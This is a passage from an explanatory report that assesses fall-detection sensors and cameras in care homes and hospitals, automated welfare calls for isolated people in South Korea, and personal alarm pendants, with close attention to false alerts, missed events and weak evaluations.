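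How often the system worked is less clear. Alalouff writes that it detected 22% of actual events in the last three months, up from less than 2% in the second half of 2021. Crikey reports that it accurately detected real falls and calls for help. The two accounts would be consistent if 22% was instead the share of alerts that were genuine. But if the system did miss more than 98% of real events for half a year, those misses were a more serious problem than the false alarms.

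Chris Picton, the health minister, called the trial a "botched rollout", though InDaily's *Thousands of false alerts in ‘botched’ aged care CCTV trial* (2022) notes that the previous government had run it. PwC, which had not reviewed the technology's capabilities, was milder and thought the trial might have allowed too little time to adapt the software to a care home. It found no evidence that the system had made care better or worse. Residents were mostly unconcerned by the false alerts, and some found the extra attention comforting. The trial cost A$839,564 against a budget of A$785,000, according to a government answer in the Parliament of South Australia's *Aged-Care CCTV Trial* (2022). The equipment was still in both buildings but had been switched off.

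### How staff stop answering

Alert fatigue sets in gradually. At first, a carer leaves the resident she is with to answer each alert, even if she only finds a colleague kneeling beside a chair. After a few weeks she knows roughly how often alerts are real. If one in 50 is real, she is right to expect the next to be false, and 49 times out of 50 it does no harm to finish buttoning a resident's cardigan before she goes. Then she begins to judge which alerts can wait, such as one from the lounge at half past ten, when two colleagues are helping people out of their chairs. Eventually she ignores some alerts altogether. Nearly all of these are false, so usually nothing bad happens and she has no reason to change.

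This is hard to reverse. A carer who doesn't go to an alert usually doesn't find out whether it was real, so she may not notice when the software improves. That could explain why staff in South Australia left alerts unanswered in the last months, when the system was at its best. But PwC wrote that staff were no longer "able" to respond to every alert, which suggests they had too much to do as well as too little trust in the system. More staff would help with the workload but wouldn't restore trust without better alerts.

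The same thing happened in north-west England, where the NHS in Lancashire and South Cumbria gave care homes low-cost radar sensors in July 2023. The homes reported false fall alerts and significant alarm fatigue. According to *Evaluation of Nobi Pilot, Lancashire and South Cumbria*, by Capstick, Akhtar and colleagues, the sensors created work without a proportionate benefit, and the NHS team looked for a different device.

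### Raising the threshold

Making the software harder to trigger can reduce false alarms, but it can also cause the software to miss real falls. A simple detector scores each movement by how closely it resembles a fall and sends an alert if the score passes a threshold. Suppose that kneeling carers mostly score about 60 out of 100 and falls mostly score about 80. A threshold of 70 would prevent most alerts about kneeling carers, but no alert would go out for a man who slides slowly off his chair and scores 55.

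Whether that is a good trade depends on how staff respond to alerts. The table covers 100 falls in an invented home, assuming that staff answer a larger share of alerts promptly when fewer are false.

| Threshold | False alerts a day | Falls detected | Alerts answered promptly | Falls reached promptly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 33 | 95 | 60% | 57 |
| Middle | 10 | 80 | 95% | 76 |
| High | 2 | 60 | 98% | 59 |

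A detector set to the middle threshold misses four times as many falls as one set to the low threshold, yet more residents get help promptly. The high and low thresholds do about equally well at getting residents prompt help, and the high one creates far less work for staff, but a manager can see far fewer of its failures. At the low threshold, 38 of the 43 falls that staff do not reach promptly are in the alert log, where anyone can count the unanswered alerts. At the high threshold, the detector misses 40 of the 41 falls that staff do not reach promptly, so the log has no record of them.

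Some bed sensors wait about two seconds after the pressure changes before raising an alert, to reduce false alarms, but *Enhancing Patient Safety Through an Integrated Internet of Things Patient Care System* notes that this delay can also keep staff from arriving in time. Similarly, turning down the microphones in South Australia presumably made faint calls for help harder to detect.

Software that separates falls from other movements more accurately can reduce false alarms without missing more falls, for example by learning to recognise a coat on a chair.

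### What counts as a normal night

English care homes have used sensors largely to space out their night checks. The government wanted more than 20% of care homes in England to have acoustic monitoring or an equivalent by March 2024, according to the law firm Anthony Collins' *The sound of change*.

A trial in Dorset, in south-west England, used sensors from the company Ally Cares. Each bedroom has a unit with a microphone and an infrared movement sensor. According to the Local Government Association's *Dorset Council*, the software takes two weeks to build a profile of how a resident typically behaves. The profile covers only nights, because homes are advised to switch the sensors off during the day. Staff then get two kinds of message on a telephone or computer. A direct alert reports a sound or movement as it happens, such as coughing, speaking or getting out of bed. A "behavioural insight"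 reports a change in the trend, such as a resident sleeping less or coughing more than usual.

The Association describes the method only as machine learning, but a simple version is easy to write down. The software counts something each night, say how often a resident gets up, and works out the average m and the typical variation s. On a later night with a count of x, it flags the resident if

(x − m) / s > k,

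where k is the threshold. A man who gets up four times every night raises no flag on the fifth trip if his nights vary enough, whereas a woman who never gets up raises one on her first. In South Australia staff were worried from the outset that the programmed events did not fit how the residents moved. A personal profile deals with part of that problem.

Two weeks is a short time to learn from, though. If a resident does something about once a month, there is a 62% chance that it won't happen in a given fortnight, so the software will probably treat it as unusual the first time. If a resident has a chest infection during those two weeks, the software will record heavy coughing as normal in their profile.

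Noise and movement set off too many alerts from the Australian cameras, whereas a listening system can miss a fall. If a resident falls quietly and then lies still, the microphone and movement sensor have hardly anything to detect, and the room can sound the same as when she is asleep.

### Mrs Y's ribs

Night checks by people also miss falls. Early on 7 December 2022, a woman in an English care home got out of bed and fell against the bed rails, then onto the floor. She crawled to the bathroom, stood up and got back into bed. Staff came about an hour later, as they did every morning, and she dressed herself with little help. In the afternoon her back ached, and staff gave her paracetamol. The next day she could not feel her legs and her speech was slurred. She went to hospital, where doctors found several broken ribs and a punctured lung.

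The home gave her son conflicting accounts of whether she had fallen. On 14 December it discovered that a camera in her room had recorded the fall. The home had installed the camera years before and did not know it was switched on.

The son complained that staff had failed to notice the fall for almost six hours. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Caldwell & Beling Ltd (22 014 846)* (2023), which calls the woman Mrs Y, found no fault in this because her assessed risk of falling was low and the home had no reason to do more than check on her regularly through the night. The Ombudsman criticised how the home handled the complaint and said the home should not have been recording without consent.

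Both the 60 minutes and the six hours understate the detection delay. Someone saw Mrs Y after an hour, but nobody knew about the fall for seven days. Carers on a night round find residents who are still on the floor, but are much less likely to notice that a resident has fallen if she has got back into bed. A movement sensor might have detected the fall, but its alert would have been one of several, because Mrs Y had already been up several times that night and a carer had brought her back to bed.

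Sometimes the checks don't happen at all. Eileen Walsh, who was 97, was supposed to have hourly checks, a motion sensor and a pressure mat at her care home in Norwich. At about 6:15 one morning in March 2020, staff heard her call out and found her on the floor with a broken hip. She died two days later. The records showed her in bed and asleep at ten checks that night, but the coroner's report, *Eileen Walsh* (Lake, 2023), states that five of those checks did not take place. The other five entries are almost exactly two hours apart, so she seems to have been checked every two hours while somebody recorded hourly checks.

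Neither the motion sensor nor the mat sounded, and the inquest could not establish whether they were faulty or nobody had set them. Walsh was supposed to have three separate protections, and all of them failed on the same night. Lake also noted that staff could not hear the alarms from some parts of the building.

John Riley, a resident in another Norfolk home, was due a check every two hours. BBC's *Care home told to take action after fatal fall* reports that nobody saw him between 3:00 and 5:25, when staff found him on the floor with a fatal neck fracture. His checks had been late ten times the month before. Staff can also be slow to answer calls for help. When Sylvia Prichard, aged 91, pressed her call button in a Surrey home one morning, staff took 17 minutes to come and found her on the floor. *Sylvia Prichard* (Crawford, 2024) records that the owner's policy was to respond within two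 to five minutes, and that the home's manager did not know of this policy.

Coroners also criticise homes that lack sensors, so a home that keeps its rounds and refuses the technology is not automatically safe. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Patricia Heaviside* describes a home where a falls service had recommended equipment in August 2023, but none was in place when the resident fell 14 months later.

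### Half as many falls in Dorset

Against that background, the results from Dorset look excellent. *Acoustic monitoring in care homes pilot shows reduction* (2026), from Bournemouth, Christchurch and Poole Council, compares six homes before and after they installed the sensors. The council's area is one of two in the trial. Falls dropped by 49.2%, unwitnessed falls in bedrooms by 58.2%, ambulance call-outs by 63.7% and transfers to hospital by 79.3%. Five of the six homes had positive results. Two thirds of the homes cut scheduled night checks, and half reported that residents slept better.

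There was no comparison group, and the homes had volunteered. Ally Cares' *Dorset ICB Case Study*, the supplier's own account, says the figures in the homes' applications showed many unwitnessed falls and regular ambulance call-outs. A home is more likely to apply after a bad period. If a home that averages 10 falls a month applies after a period with 14 a month and then returns to its average, its falls drop by 29% without any sensor.

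The homes supplied the fall counts and, according to Ally Cares, differed in how they defined, recorded and escalated falls. A better detector should, if anything, raise the count at first. In the Japanese facility with ceiling cameras, staff had recorded only 21 of 74 falls, so a system that alerted them to even some of the others would have increased the recorded total.

That makes the sixth home hard to interpret. Ally Cares discloses that total falls rose there and takes this as a sign that local practice needs attention. It could also mean that the sensors were finding falls that staff used to miss. The Dorset health and care partnership similarly attributed a 29.6% rise in the number of residents classed as at high risk of falling to better identification of risk. If recording changed that much, it may have changed the count of falls as well.

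It is also unclear whether the 49.2% covers falls at all hours. Suppose that it does, that half of the falls happen by day, and that the sensors are off by day and make no difference then. Night-time falls would have to drop by 0.492 / 0.5, or 98%, which is hard to believe. Either the total covers only nights, as a Dorset councillor described it, or something besides the alerts was reducing falls. For example, better sleep might make residents steadier on their feet the next day, or falls may have been returning to normal after an unusually bad period.

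These figures include a fall that the sensor missed only if someone learned of it another way. A carer may find the resident still on the floor, the resident may tell somebody, or an injury may be visible. Homes that cut their night checks have fewer chances to find a resident on the floor, so cutting checks makes a missed fall both more dangerous and less likely to be counted.

Ambulance call-outs and hospital transfers are better evidence, since a broken hip is hard to overlook, but they can still mislead. Mrs Y went to hospital with a drooping face and slurred speech, so a home that counted only transfers after known falls would not have included her transfer. The council also published percentages without the underlying counts, and in six homes a 79.3% drop in transfers could reflect a small number of people.

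Other favourable figures have the same weakness. A trial of the same company's system with four care providers in Surrey found 57% fewer falls and 50% fewer hospital admissions, according to NHS Surrey and Sussex's *Falls prevention and detection technology cuts hospital admissions in half*. The organisers chose the providers they thought would benefit most.

### Seven homes against the rest of Cornwall

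An evaluation in Cornwall shows how much a comparison group can change the conclusion. In 2024, seven care homes there each tried one of four fall-prevention systems, which were based on ceiling sensors, sound or wearable devices. Cornwall Council's *Sensor based falls prevention technology pilot* compares the seven with the rest, using ambulance records for 183 care homes in the county going back to April 2021.

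Falls and ambulance call-outs went down in the pilot homes, but they had been going down across the county since before the pilot began. The ambulance service was also increasingly handling suitable calls by telephone, so it sent fewer ambulances even when homes reported an incident. The evaluators concluded that the sensors' effect was "at best modest". If they had had only the before-and-after figures for the seven homes, as in Dorset, the pilot would have looked successful.

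The Dorset result could still be right. Cornwall mixed four products in a handful of homes, so the combined results could have hidden a good one, and several homes with the same ceiling system recorded very few falls. In some of the remaining homes, televisions, radios and creaky floors set off the sensors, and both false alerts and missed detections reduced staff trust.

The evaluation by Capstick and colleagues in Lancashire and South Cumbria is more encouraging. It covers about 800 Nobi ceiling lamps, which use cameras and software to detect falls. Staff of the NHS body that ran the programme wrote the report with researchers at Lancaster University. The lamps first ran in a learning mode, recording falls without alerting anyone, and later began to alert staff. The same detector counted falls in both periods, so the comparison does not depend on staff records, which can change. The drawback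 is that staff were not alerted to residents the lamps recorded on the floor during the learning period.

Recorded falls went down from 1.85 to 1.28 per resident per month, and the average staff response time went down from 11 minutes to 3. Total ambulance call-outs dropped by 23% relative to homes without lamps. The ambulance figures came from the ambulance service, but the falls data came from Nobi and, for both periods, leave out any falls the lamps missed. The programme had also selected homes with many recent call-outs, so some of the 23% drop may again be a return to normal.

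The results became more modest as the trials grew. The reported results of Nobi's first small pilot in the region, with lamps in eight bedrooms of one home, were 84% fewer falls, detection of every fall, and a cut in response times from 57 minutes to under 2. In the larger evaluation, falls went down by about a third, and staff had been responding in 11 minutes even without alerts. The improvement was still worthwhile, and the larger evaluation is a much better guide to what another home could expect.

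### Two trials on hospital wards

The most carefully designed studies come from hospitals, where patients are sicker and more staff are awake at night. They also test alarms that go off as someone leaves the bed, before any fall.

*Falls and Nursing Workload in Hospitalized Older Adults With Delirium* (Eichenbrenner, Glaser and colleagues, 2026) compared a ceiling radar with a pressure mat beside the bed on a Swiss ward for patients with delirium, a state of acute confusion. Patients went to whichever room was free. They fell while leaving the bed 11.5 times per 1,000 patient days with the radar and 22.6 times with the mat, and the radar rooms also had fewer warnings per day. These rates correspond to only 12 falls with the radar and 17 with the mat. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of a fall were 3.76 times as high with the mat, but the confidence interval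 ran from 1.25 to 11.27, so the radar's true advantage could be small or very large.

The researchers checked possible falls on thermal video as well as in staff records, which is clearly better than relying on incident reports. But only a warning or fall alarm triggered a recording, so the count would still have missed any fall that set off neither and that nobody wrote down. The ward had also helped to develop the radar. Every patient had one sensor or the other, so the study cannot show how a sensor compares with a nurse's rounds.

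In *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 18 hospital wards in Melbourne to either reduce or stop their use of bed and chair alarms, and randomised the date when each ward did so. Beforehand, a committee from the hospitals had decided that alarms would have to prevent at least 2 falls per 1,000 bed days to justify the money, staff time and lost sleep they involved.

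With fewer alarms, the best estimate was 0.22 more falls per 1,000 bed days, and the upper limit of the confidence interval was just below 2. With no alarms, the estimate was 0.90 more and the upper limit was 3.68, so the trial could not rule out an increase that the committee would have considered too large. Patients on the wards that gave up alarms said alarms disturbed their sleep less. The wards did not follow the plan perfectly, and those meant to have no alarms went without them in only 29 of 45 months, counting each ward's months separately.

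These results fit the experience in South Australia. Putting an alarm on every bed may prevent few more falls than using alarms for a few patients. An earlier study that Pu and colleagues cite found that 52% of such alarms were false. In long-term care, *Enhancing Quality of Resident Care and Staff Efficiency Through Implementation of Sensors* also found that alerts alone were not enough to reduce falls significantly, although staff said they needed fewer intrusive checks at night.

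### Taking the rounds away

None of these trials assigned some homes to keep their night rounds and others to make them less often once sensors were installed. Yet homes are already reducing their rounds on a large scale. *Modernising night time care*, a report by the care providers' trade body Care England, describes six Quantum Care homes where staff made nearly 94,000 physical night checks in three months, which took more than 8,000 staff hours. After the homes introduced acoustic monitoring, routine room entries fell by 90%, while staff carried out more than 900,000 "virtual checks".

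The old checks took about five minutes each, so virtual checks save substantial time, and residents who sleep through the night also benefit. But the 900,000 virtual checks all depend on the same sensors, so they do not amount to ten times as much checking. Repeated checks can all miss a resident who has fallen and is lying quietly in a corner. Navdeep Alg, the GP who leads a trial of the technology for South West London ICB, says it will not totally replace physical checks.

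A home could check its sensors by keeping the old rounds for the first few months and recording every resident a carer finds on the floor without an alert. This would count missed falls directly, but it would leave out residents who, like Mrs Y, were back in bed by the time of the round. At the average rate, a home with 50 residents has only about three night-time falls a month, so several homes would need to pool their counts before any of them cut the rounds.

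## Automated welfare calls to people living alone in South Korea

A person who lives alone may go weeks without a scheduled visit, whereas residents of a care home that drops its night rounds are still seen by the day staff each morning. South Korean law defines *godoksa*, or lonely death, as the death of someone who lives cut off from family, neighbours and friends, whether from illness, suicide or another cause. There were 2,412 such deaths in 2017 and 3,661 in 2023, according to 보건복지부's *2026년 고독‧고립 예방 및 관리 사업 운영 지침* (2026), the health ministry's guidelines for local governments. All 229 cities, counties and districts take part in the ministry's prevention programme and can use its funding for automated checks.

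### What counts as a sign of life

Software first helps decide which people officials should check on. Since February 2026 a national database has combined 27 kinds of record from 14 types of organisation, including power cuts, unpaid rent, missed health insurance payments and diagnoses of alcohol-related illness. Four times a year it produces about 45,000 names for local offices. An official phones or visits each person and fills in a ten-question form worth up to 13 points. A score of six or more counts as a risk of lonely death, and the official decides whether someone who scores between one and five is at risk. Someone who has spoken to nobody for a week and has nobody to turn to gets only two points for that.

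People on the list may then get regular check-ins from a volunteer, from whoever delivers their yoghurt, or from a machine. Local governments use several kinds of automated checks to judge whether someone needs a visit that day. In Gwangju, software telephones each person once a week at an agreed time and asks about meals, exercise, health and any problems. Staff review the results, and an official from the neighbourhood office follows up unanswered calls and requests for help. Other schemes monitor electricity meters for unusual readings. A smart plug measures the light in the room and the power used by an appliance such as a television. In Hapcheon, a rural county, an app texts a registered guardian if nobody has touched the phone for 12 hours, and the texts also go to welfare officials or, at night, to the county's duty room.

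경향신문, a national newspaper, reports a case from a survey of users in Seoul. An older person got a phone call saying that the television had been off for 11 hours and 38 minutes and asking about meals and a hospital visit. The person was well and had been at the senior centre. The call settled the matter, so no one had to travel.

Most of these schemes treat silence as an alarm, as link supervision does, but they check on a person rather than a device. Some faults are therefore harmless. If a phone's battery is flat, the call goes unanswered and an official looks into it. But the alert rule has to suit what the system measures. If the plug raises an alert only when a television has stayed off too long, someone who collapses while the television is on will seem to be fine.

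It is hard to say how many people automated checks cover today. Lyu, Kim and Park (2025), in *AI Services to Prevent Solitary Death in South Korea*, give figures for three major technology companies' services, but only from 2021 to 2023. More than 100 municipalities had adopted the internet company Naver's calls by 2023, SK Telecom's calls went to over 20,000 older people by the end of 2022, and local governments had handed out more than 30,000 of KT's smart speakers. Some people may be counted more than once. For 2025, 장 (2026), in *2025년 ‘고립사 위험자’ 11만명 찾아냈다*, reports that officials newly identified about 110,000 people at risk of dying alone, and that seven in ten of those who got support from the programme received check-ins, which can be human or automated. The veterans' ministry is expanding its automated service from 980 people in 2025 to about 3,000 in 2026.

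### Forty-eight hours in Seogwipo

In April 2026 Seogwipo, a city on the island of Jeju, began a pilot for 34 people aged 40 to 64, two from each of its 17 districts. The reporter 문 describes the steps in *서귀포시, 스마트폰 앱으로 중장년 고독사 예방 첫 추진*. A smartphone app tracks the person's calls and movement and sends a daily message. After 24 hours without a response, the phone vibrates and sounds a loud alarm. If the person does not react, software telephones them. If there is still no response after 48 hours, the security company KT Telecop sends someone from its control centre to the home. The company reports to the local office, which then makes its own visit.

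Suppose that a man of 55 sends a text at 10 pm on Monday and puts his phone beside the bed. At 7 am on Tuesday he gets up, has a stroke in the kitchen and cannot move. The alarm sounds at 10 pm on Tuesday, 15 hours after the stroke, and he can't reach the phone. The software rings him, and he can't reach it then either. The control centre sends somebody at 10 pm on Wednesday, 39 hours after the stroke. The delay is therefore 48 hours minus however long the phone had already been idle. (This assumes that both time limits run from the last activity. 문's wording could also mean 48 hours after the unanswered call, and then the visit would come a day or so later.)

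The alarm and the call do little for someone who needs help, because anyone who can reach the phone to answer it could usually have called for help. The exceptions are people who are confused, and people who would not ask for help but might accept it when the alarm or phone rings. The alarm and the call mainly prevent needless visits to people who left their phone in a coat pocket.

A weekly call on its own is slower. If someone collapses at a random moment, the next call comes 3.5 days later on average. Only about two in seven such calls would come within 48 hours, early enough to lead to a visit sooner than the Seogwipo app would, and then only if an official set out as soon as the call went unanswered. The table gives the time until a check first goes unanswered.

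| Check | Average wait | Longest wait | When somebody sets out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekly call | 3.5 days | 7 days | When an official decides |
| Two calls a week, evenly spaced | 42 hours | 3.5 days | When an official decides |
| Daily call | 12 hours | 24 hours | When an official decides |
| Hapcheon app | Under 12 hours | 12 hours | When a guardian or official decides |
| Seogwipo app | Under 24 hours | 24 hours | 48 hours after the last activity |

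All of these intervals are too long to help with choking or a cardiac arrest, which kill within minutes. Stroke treatment works best in the first few hours, so help will reach the man in the kitchen too late for that, although he may still be alive on Wednesday night. Someone with a broken hip can survive two days on the floor, but will be dehydrated and may have pressure sores and muscle damage. A visit after 48 hours can save these people's lives but can't prevent the injury. A weekly interval is short enough only for slower harms, such as eating less and less, running out of tablets or becoming depressed. Lyu and colleagues write that case managers noticed missed meals and medication more often after SK Telecom's calls started.

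If the person has already died, a visitor can only find the body. Finding it early still matters to relatives and neighbours, and may allow a pathologist to determine the cause of death. But a death in isolation is a lonely death however soon someone finds the body, so Seogwipo's path could work as planned without reducing the number of lonely deaths.

With only 34 people, the city could probably act sooner without making many needless visits. Suppose each person leaves the phone untouched for 12 hours once a month for some harmless reason, and the automated call resolves nine in ten of these cases. A 12-hour limit would then cause three or four needless visits a month. For 3,000 people, it would cause about 300, and a city would need a better reason to make that many visits, or a more selective rule.

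### Sixty-four visits in Donghae

Donghae, an east-coast city of about 87,000 people, has a longer record of what happens after an alert. Since September 2024 it has analysed electricity use, phone traffic and app use for people at high risk. An unusual pattern triggered an automated call and, if necessary, a visit from a welfare official. By April 2026 the scheme had covered about 100 people and led to 64 visits, according to 서 in *동해시 ‘AI 안부확인’…현장 출동체계 확대*.

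That is about one visit every nine days for the whole city, or one for each person every two and a half years. Officials complained throughout of too much work and of difficulty responding at night and on public holidays, though this number of visits seems very manageable. They make the visits on top of their other work. In 세계일보's *복지사 1명이 100명 발굴… 접촉 응해도 10명 중 3명 ‘재고립’*, part of an August 2026 newspaper investigation, a health ministry official says that one person in a local office may have to seek out more than 100 people at risk.

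Office hours are the bigger problem, because analysing data around the clock helps little if alerts wait until Monday. An office open from nine to six on weekdays covers 45 of the 168 hours in a week, so an alert at a random time has a 73% chance of arriving when it is closed. The weekend closure, from six on Friday evening to nine on Monday morning, lasts 63 hours, which is longer than Seogwipo's whole process takes from the last activity to the visit.

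In April 2026 Donghae therefore added a control centre whose staff go out when the automated check cannot establish that someone is well, or when a case is urgent. This addresses the gap the officials had described. However, 서 does not report what the 64 visits found, which we would need to know to judge the detection itself. The scheme mostly produced false alarms if 60 of the people were at the senior centre, but it worked remarkably well if 20 needed a doctor. There is also no count of people who needed help while their electricity and phone data looked normal.

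### When nobody answers

An unanswered call is informative only if the person usually answers. Suppose that someone who has collapsed never picks up, and that when they are well they miss a share m of their calls. An unanswered call then multiplies the odds that they have collapsed by

1 / m.

Suppose there is a 1 in 5,000 chance that a given person is lying helpless when the phone rings. For a woman who normally misses one call in 20, an unanswered call raises the chance to about 1 in 250. By the earlier rule for sending a carer, an official should go if leaving her on the floor is more than 250 times as bad as a wasted trip. For a man who never answers, m is 1, so an unanswered call leaves the chance at 1 in 5,000. The calls give him no protection, even though the software dials his number every week and he is listed as receiving a service.

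In *Who is left behind?*, Choi, Khor and colleagues studied 2,990 people in Jeongeup, a rural area in the south-west, who had agreed to receive Naver's automated calls. Their average age was 78, and 36% lived alone. Each person got 12 or 13 calls over three months, and 11.2% of the group, about 335 people, answered none. If an official had visited after every unanswered call, these people alone would have required about 335 visits a week.

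People with lower incomes or more difficulty with daily activities, who are among those with the greatest need, were more likely never to answer. People who lived with others were also more likely never to answer, but this is less worrying because somebody else is in the house. The other results support using the calls. Older people, people living alone and people with more symptoms of depression answered more often, while people with smartphones answered less often. How often someone saw or spoke to family and friends made no clear difference.

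This is encouraging for a service aimed at a depressed widow of 85 with an old telephone. It is less encouraging for Seogwipo's service, whose participants are under 65 and must own a smartphone. But the study's participants had an average age of 78, so it provides little evidence about people of 50. Younger people at risk can also be harder to persuade to accept help. An official in Seoul told 세계일보 that most of the middle-aged men her district finds want food or money, and otherwise want to be left alone.

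Calling again helps when someone was in the bath, but not when they are out for the day, cannot hear the phone or do not want to talk to a machine. In its guidelines, 보건복지부 advises officials to combine devices to suit the person and to set a rule for what happens when contact stops, but leaves the time limit to each local government. It treats answering neither the door nor the phone as a sign of the highest risk, but warns that repeated knocking can frighten the person. It suggests hanging a parcel on the door handle and checking at the next visit whether it has been taken, which would at least show that somebody is alive.

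Finding out why a resident has not responded can take a long time. An official in the city of Gumi, who handles her town's high-risk households alone, spent a month looking for a resident she could not contact, fearing that something had happened inside the home. A neighbour eventually told her that the resident had moved away.

### Rescues, and a death found after 20 days

Herald Corp describes five cases in which AI speakers or care robots brought help. A man in his seventies in Gumi felt dizzy and shaky from low blood sugar and shouted to his speaker to save him. A man in his eighties in Daejeon fell out of bed and broke a bone, and called to his speaker because his mobile phone was out of reach. Two others asked a robot for help. In the fifth case, a man with depression told his robot several times that he wanted to die, and it alerted a monitoring centre. Police found him in great distress,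 according to 경향신문.

A weekly call could not have provided these benefits, and the man in Daejeon could not have answered one. But in every case the person was conscious and spoke to the device, so the cases don't show that automated calls or monitoring for changes in activity can find somebody who is unable to ask for help.

An account in the ministry's guidelines comes closer. In Incheon, a smart plug registered only that something was unusual, and a neighbourhood volunteer went to check. She found an older person who had trouble moving and could no longer look after themselves. The person received help with cleaning and medical care, and their health improved. The account won a prize in a competition for volunteers, so it is hardly typical, but it shows the method working on the kind of slow decline it suits best.

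The best evidence on failures is an analysis of 262 isolated deaths by the newspaper 세계일보 and a team under Na Ju-young, a professor of forensic medicine at Pusan National University. The newspaper's *10명 중 1명 공적 지원받았는데도 ‘지키진 못했다’* reports that 26 of the people, or 9.9%, had been receiving regular visits or contact from public services. The article mentions no automated check, so these deaths can't be counted as failures of AI monitoring. It describes four of the 26 deaths individually. Two of the people got telephone calls from an official, and two got daily visits from a care worker. It describes the other 22 only in general terms, as people whom officials, care workers and others visited or contacted at intervals.

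The visits did not cover the evenings, and one man choked to death after his care worker had gone home. Another man died in the sea. The other two deaths show how regular calls can fail. An official called a man in his fifties in Busan, who had cirrhosis and diabetes, once a week. After he stopped answering, officials eventually forced the door and found that he had been dead for 20 days, too long for an autopsy to establish the cause. A man in his sixties with a spinal disability got a call every day, and the official found him three days after he died.

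If the calls kept to their schedule, the first unanswered one in Busan came within seven days of the death, and at least 13 more days passed before anyone went in. For the second man, at least two of the three days came after the first unanswered call. Most of the delay in both cases came after that call, so calling more often would have done little to shorten it. With a fixed limit like Seogwipo's, both men would probably have been found sooner, though not necessarily alive, so in this respect the automated scheme compares well with the human one.

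Such cases may be missing from the official statistics. 세계일보 reports that the government's survey does not classify a death as isolated if the person was already under public care. If automated calls count as public care, putting more people on the call list will lower the official number of isolated deaths, whether or not the calls save anyone. Yet when a registered person dies, the ministry's own guidelines do cover the cost of clearing and cleaning their home.

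### More calls, or fewer visits?

A randomised trial at Seoul National University should provide better evidence on some of this. ISRCTN's *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence care call service for older adults* (2025), an entry in a public register of trials, describes the design. The researchers recruited people aged 65 or over from four welfare centres, all of whom already received a public care service with home visits and telephone checks. For 12 weeks, some participants, chosen at random, also get two automated calls a week, while the rest continue as before. Each call covers one to three of eight topics, including meals, sleep, mood and medication, and the software tries up to three more times if nobody answers. Final enrolment was 400, against a target of 294.

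The main outcome is loneliness, which participants report in a questionnaire before and after the 12 weeks. The researchers also measure participants' depression, frailty and sense of safety, and the workload and burnout of the participants' care workers. The trial is registered as double-blind, but people will almost certainly notice whether a machine is phoning them, and this may affect their answers. The register entry, last edited in August 2025, contains no results, and the researchers intend to publish by March 2027.

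Even a clear improvement in loneliness would not show that the calls find people in trouble. If 1 in 100 participants a year died alone, a group of 200 would have about 0.5 such deaths in 12 weeks, far too few to compare. The trial also excludes people who have difficulty communicating because of dementia or mental illness. Everyone in the trial keeps their visits, so a good result would not support replacing visits with calls.

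The case for the calls is that the alternative is often no contact at all. Phoning 100 people once a week for ten minutes each would take an official nearly 17 hours, close to half of a working week. Software can make those calls, leaving the official to follow up with people who did not answer or who asked for something. 경향신문 cites a forecast that South Korea will be short of up to 710,000 care workers by 2032, and quotes users who prefer the calls to children who are too busy to ring. Check-ins also suit people who refuse all other help. Field workers told 세계일보 that check-ins should not be dismissed, because staying in contact is the first step out of isolation.

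Critics fear that this first step will become the whole service. Na, speaking of calls made by people, says that a weekly call from the government only establishes whether someone is alive. Kim Jin-hwan, a researcher at Seoul National University, worries that treating AI as a cure-all will push aside the debate about how to distribute public resources. The way money has been spent gives some support to these concerns. According to 장, seven in ten of those helped in 2025 got check-ins, but only 14% got help building social ties. Gumi expanded its budget and bought AI speakers and a 24-hour dispatch service, but the number of staff stayed the same.

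None of this shows that a city has cut visits because of automated calls, and in Donghae the technology led to visits that might not otherwise have happened. The likelier danger is that the calls make it easier not to hire anyone. The ministry judges local governments by the share of newly identified people who receive some service. By that measure, a weekly automated call presumably counts as much as the work of a welfare centre in Seoul, whose staff say it can take two years of notes, parcels and visits to get one person to come outside.

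The ministry could learn much more from records it already has. When a local office reports a suspected lonely death, the new national system automatically fills in the person's history of benefits, counselling and earlier risk alerts. If the form also gave the dates of the last answered call and of someone opening the door, officials could see how many people died while on a call list and how long after their last answered call anyone went to check.

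## Personal alarms that are not pressed or do not connect

With a personal alarm, the person in trouble has to start the call, whereas someone who gets an automated welfare call in South Korea only has to answer it. She presses a button on a pendant or wristband, a base unit in her home dials a monitoring centre, and an operator talks to her through the unit and sends help if she needs it. About two million people in the UK use these services, according to the *Telecare National Action Plan* (2025), a policy paper for England by the government's health and technology departments (DHSC and DSIT). The basic alarm has no software that judges whether she has fallen, so it is easy to see two other failures, in which she doesn't press the button or the call doesn't arrive after she presses it.

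### 113 falls without a call

The classic evidence on alarms that are not pressed is now old. *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor* (Fleming and Brayne, 2008) followed 110 people aged over 90, mostly in Cambridge, for a year or until they died. They lived in their own homes, in sheltered housing (flats with a warden on call) or in care homes. Participants reported their falls by telephone or in a weekly postal report. A nurse then rang or visited to ask whether they had got up without help, how long they had been on the floor and whether they had called anyone.

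Sixty-six of them fell, 265 times in all, and 20 of the 66 lay on the floor for an hour or more at least once. Lying there that long can cause pressure sores, dehydration, hypothermia and pneumonia, regardless of any injury from the fall itself.

In 143 of the falls, the person was alone and could not get up. They had a pendant or call bell in 141 of these falls but did not use it in 113. (Someone who fell several times is counted each time.) Of the 113 falls in which the alarm was not used, 37 left the person on the floor for more than an hour. The same happened in one, or perhaps two, of the 28 falls in which the person did use it. In the certain case, a care-home resident took over an hour to crawl round her bed to the bell. The comparison probably overstates how much the alarm helps, since people who manage to press a button tend to be in a better state than people who don't.

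Dementia explains part of this. Thirteen of the 24 fallers with severe cognitive impairment had a long lie, against 7 of the other 42, and no other personal characteristic predicted one. But many people who understood the alarm didn't use it. One kept the pendant on the back of a chair because she didn't have to wear it yet. Another put hers on the bedside table at bedtime, lost her balance undressing and lay on the floor until she caught the attention of someone delivering a newspaper the next morning. A woman who was wearing hers didn't press it because she was afraid of being taken to hospital, and others wanted to get up by themselves.

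Alarms have improved since then, but these reasons have little to do with the technology, and a better pendant would still not help someone who had left it on the back of a chair.

### Leaving out the button

Fleming and Brayne suggested automatic fall detectors for people who are unlikely to call for help. The updated ceiling cameras that Kamo and colleagues tested in Japan caught 67.6% of falls. At that rate, a detector would have reported about 76 of the 113 falls in which nobody used an alarm.

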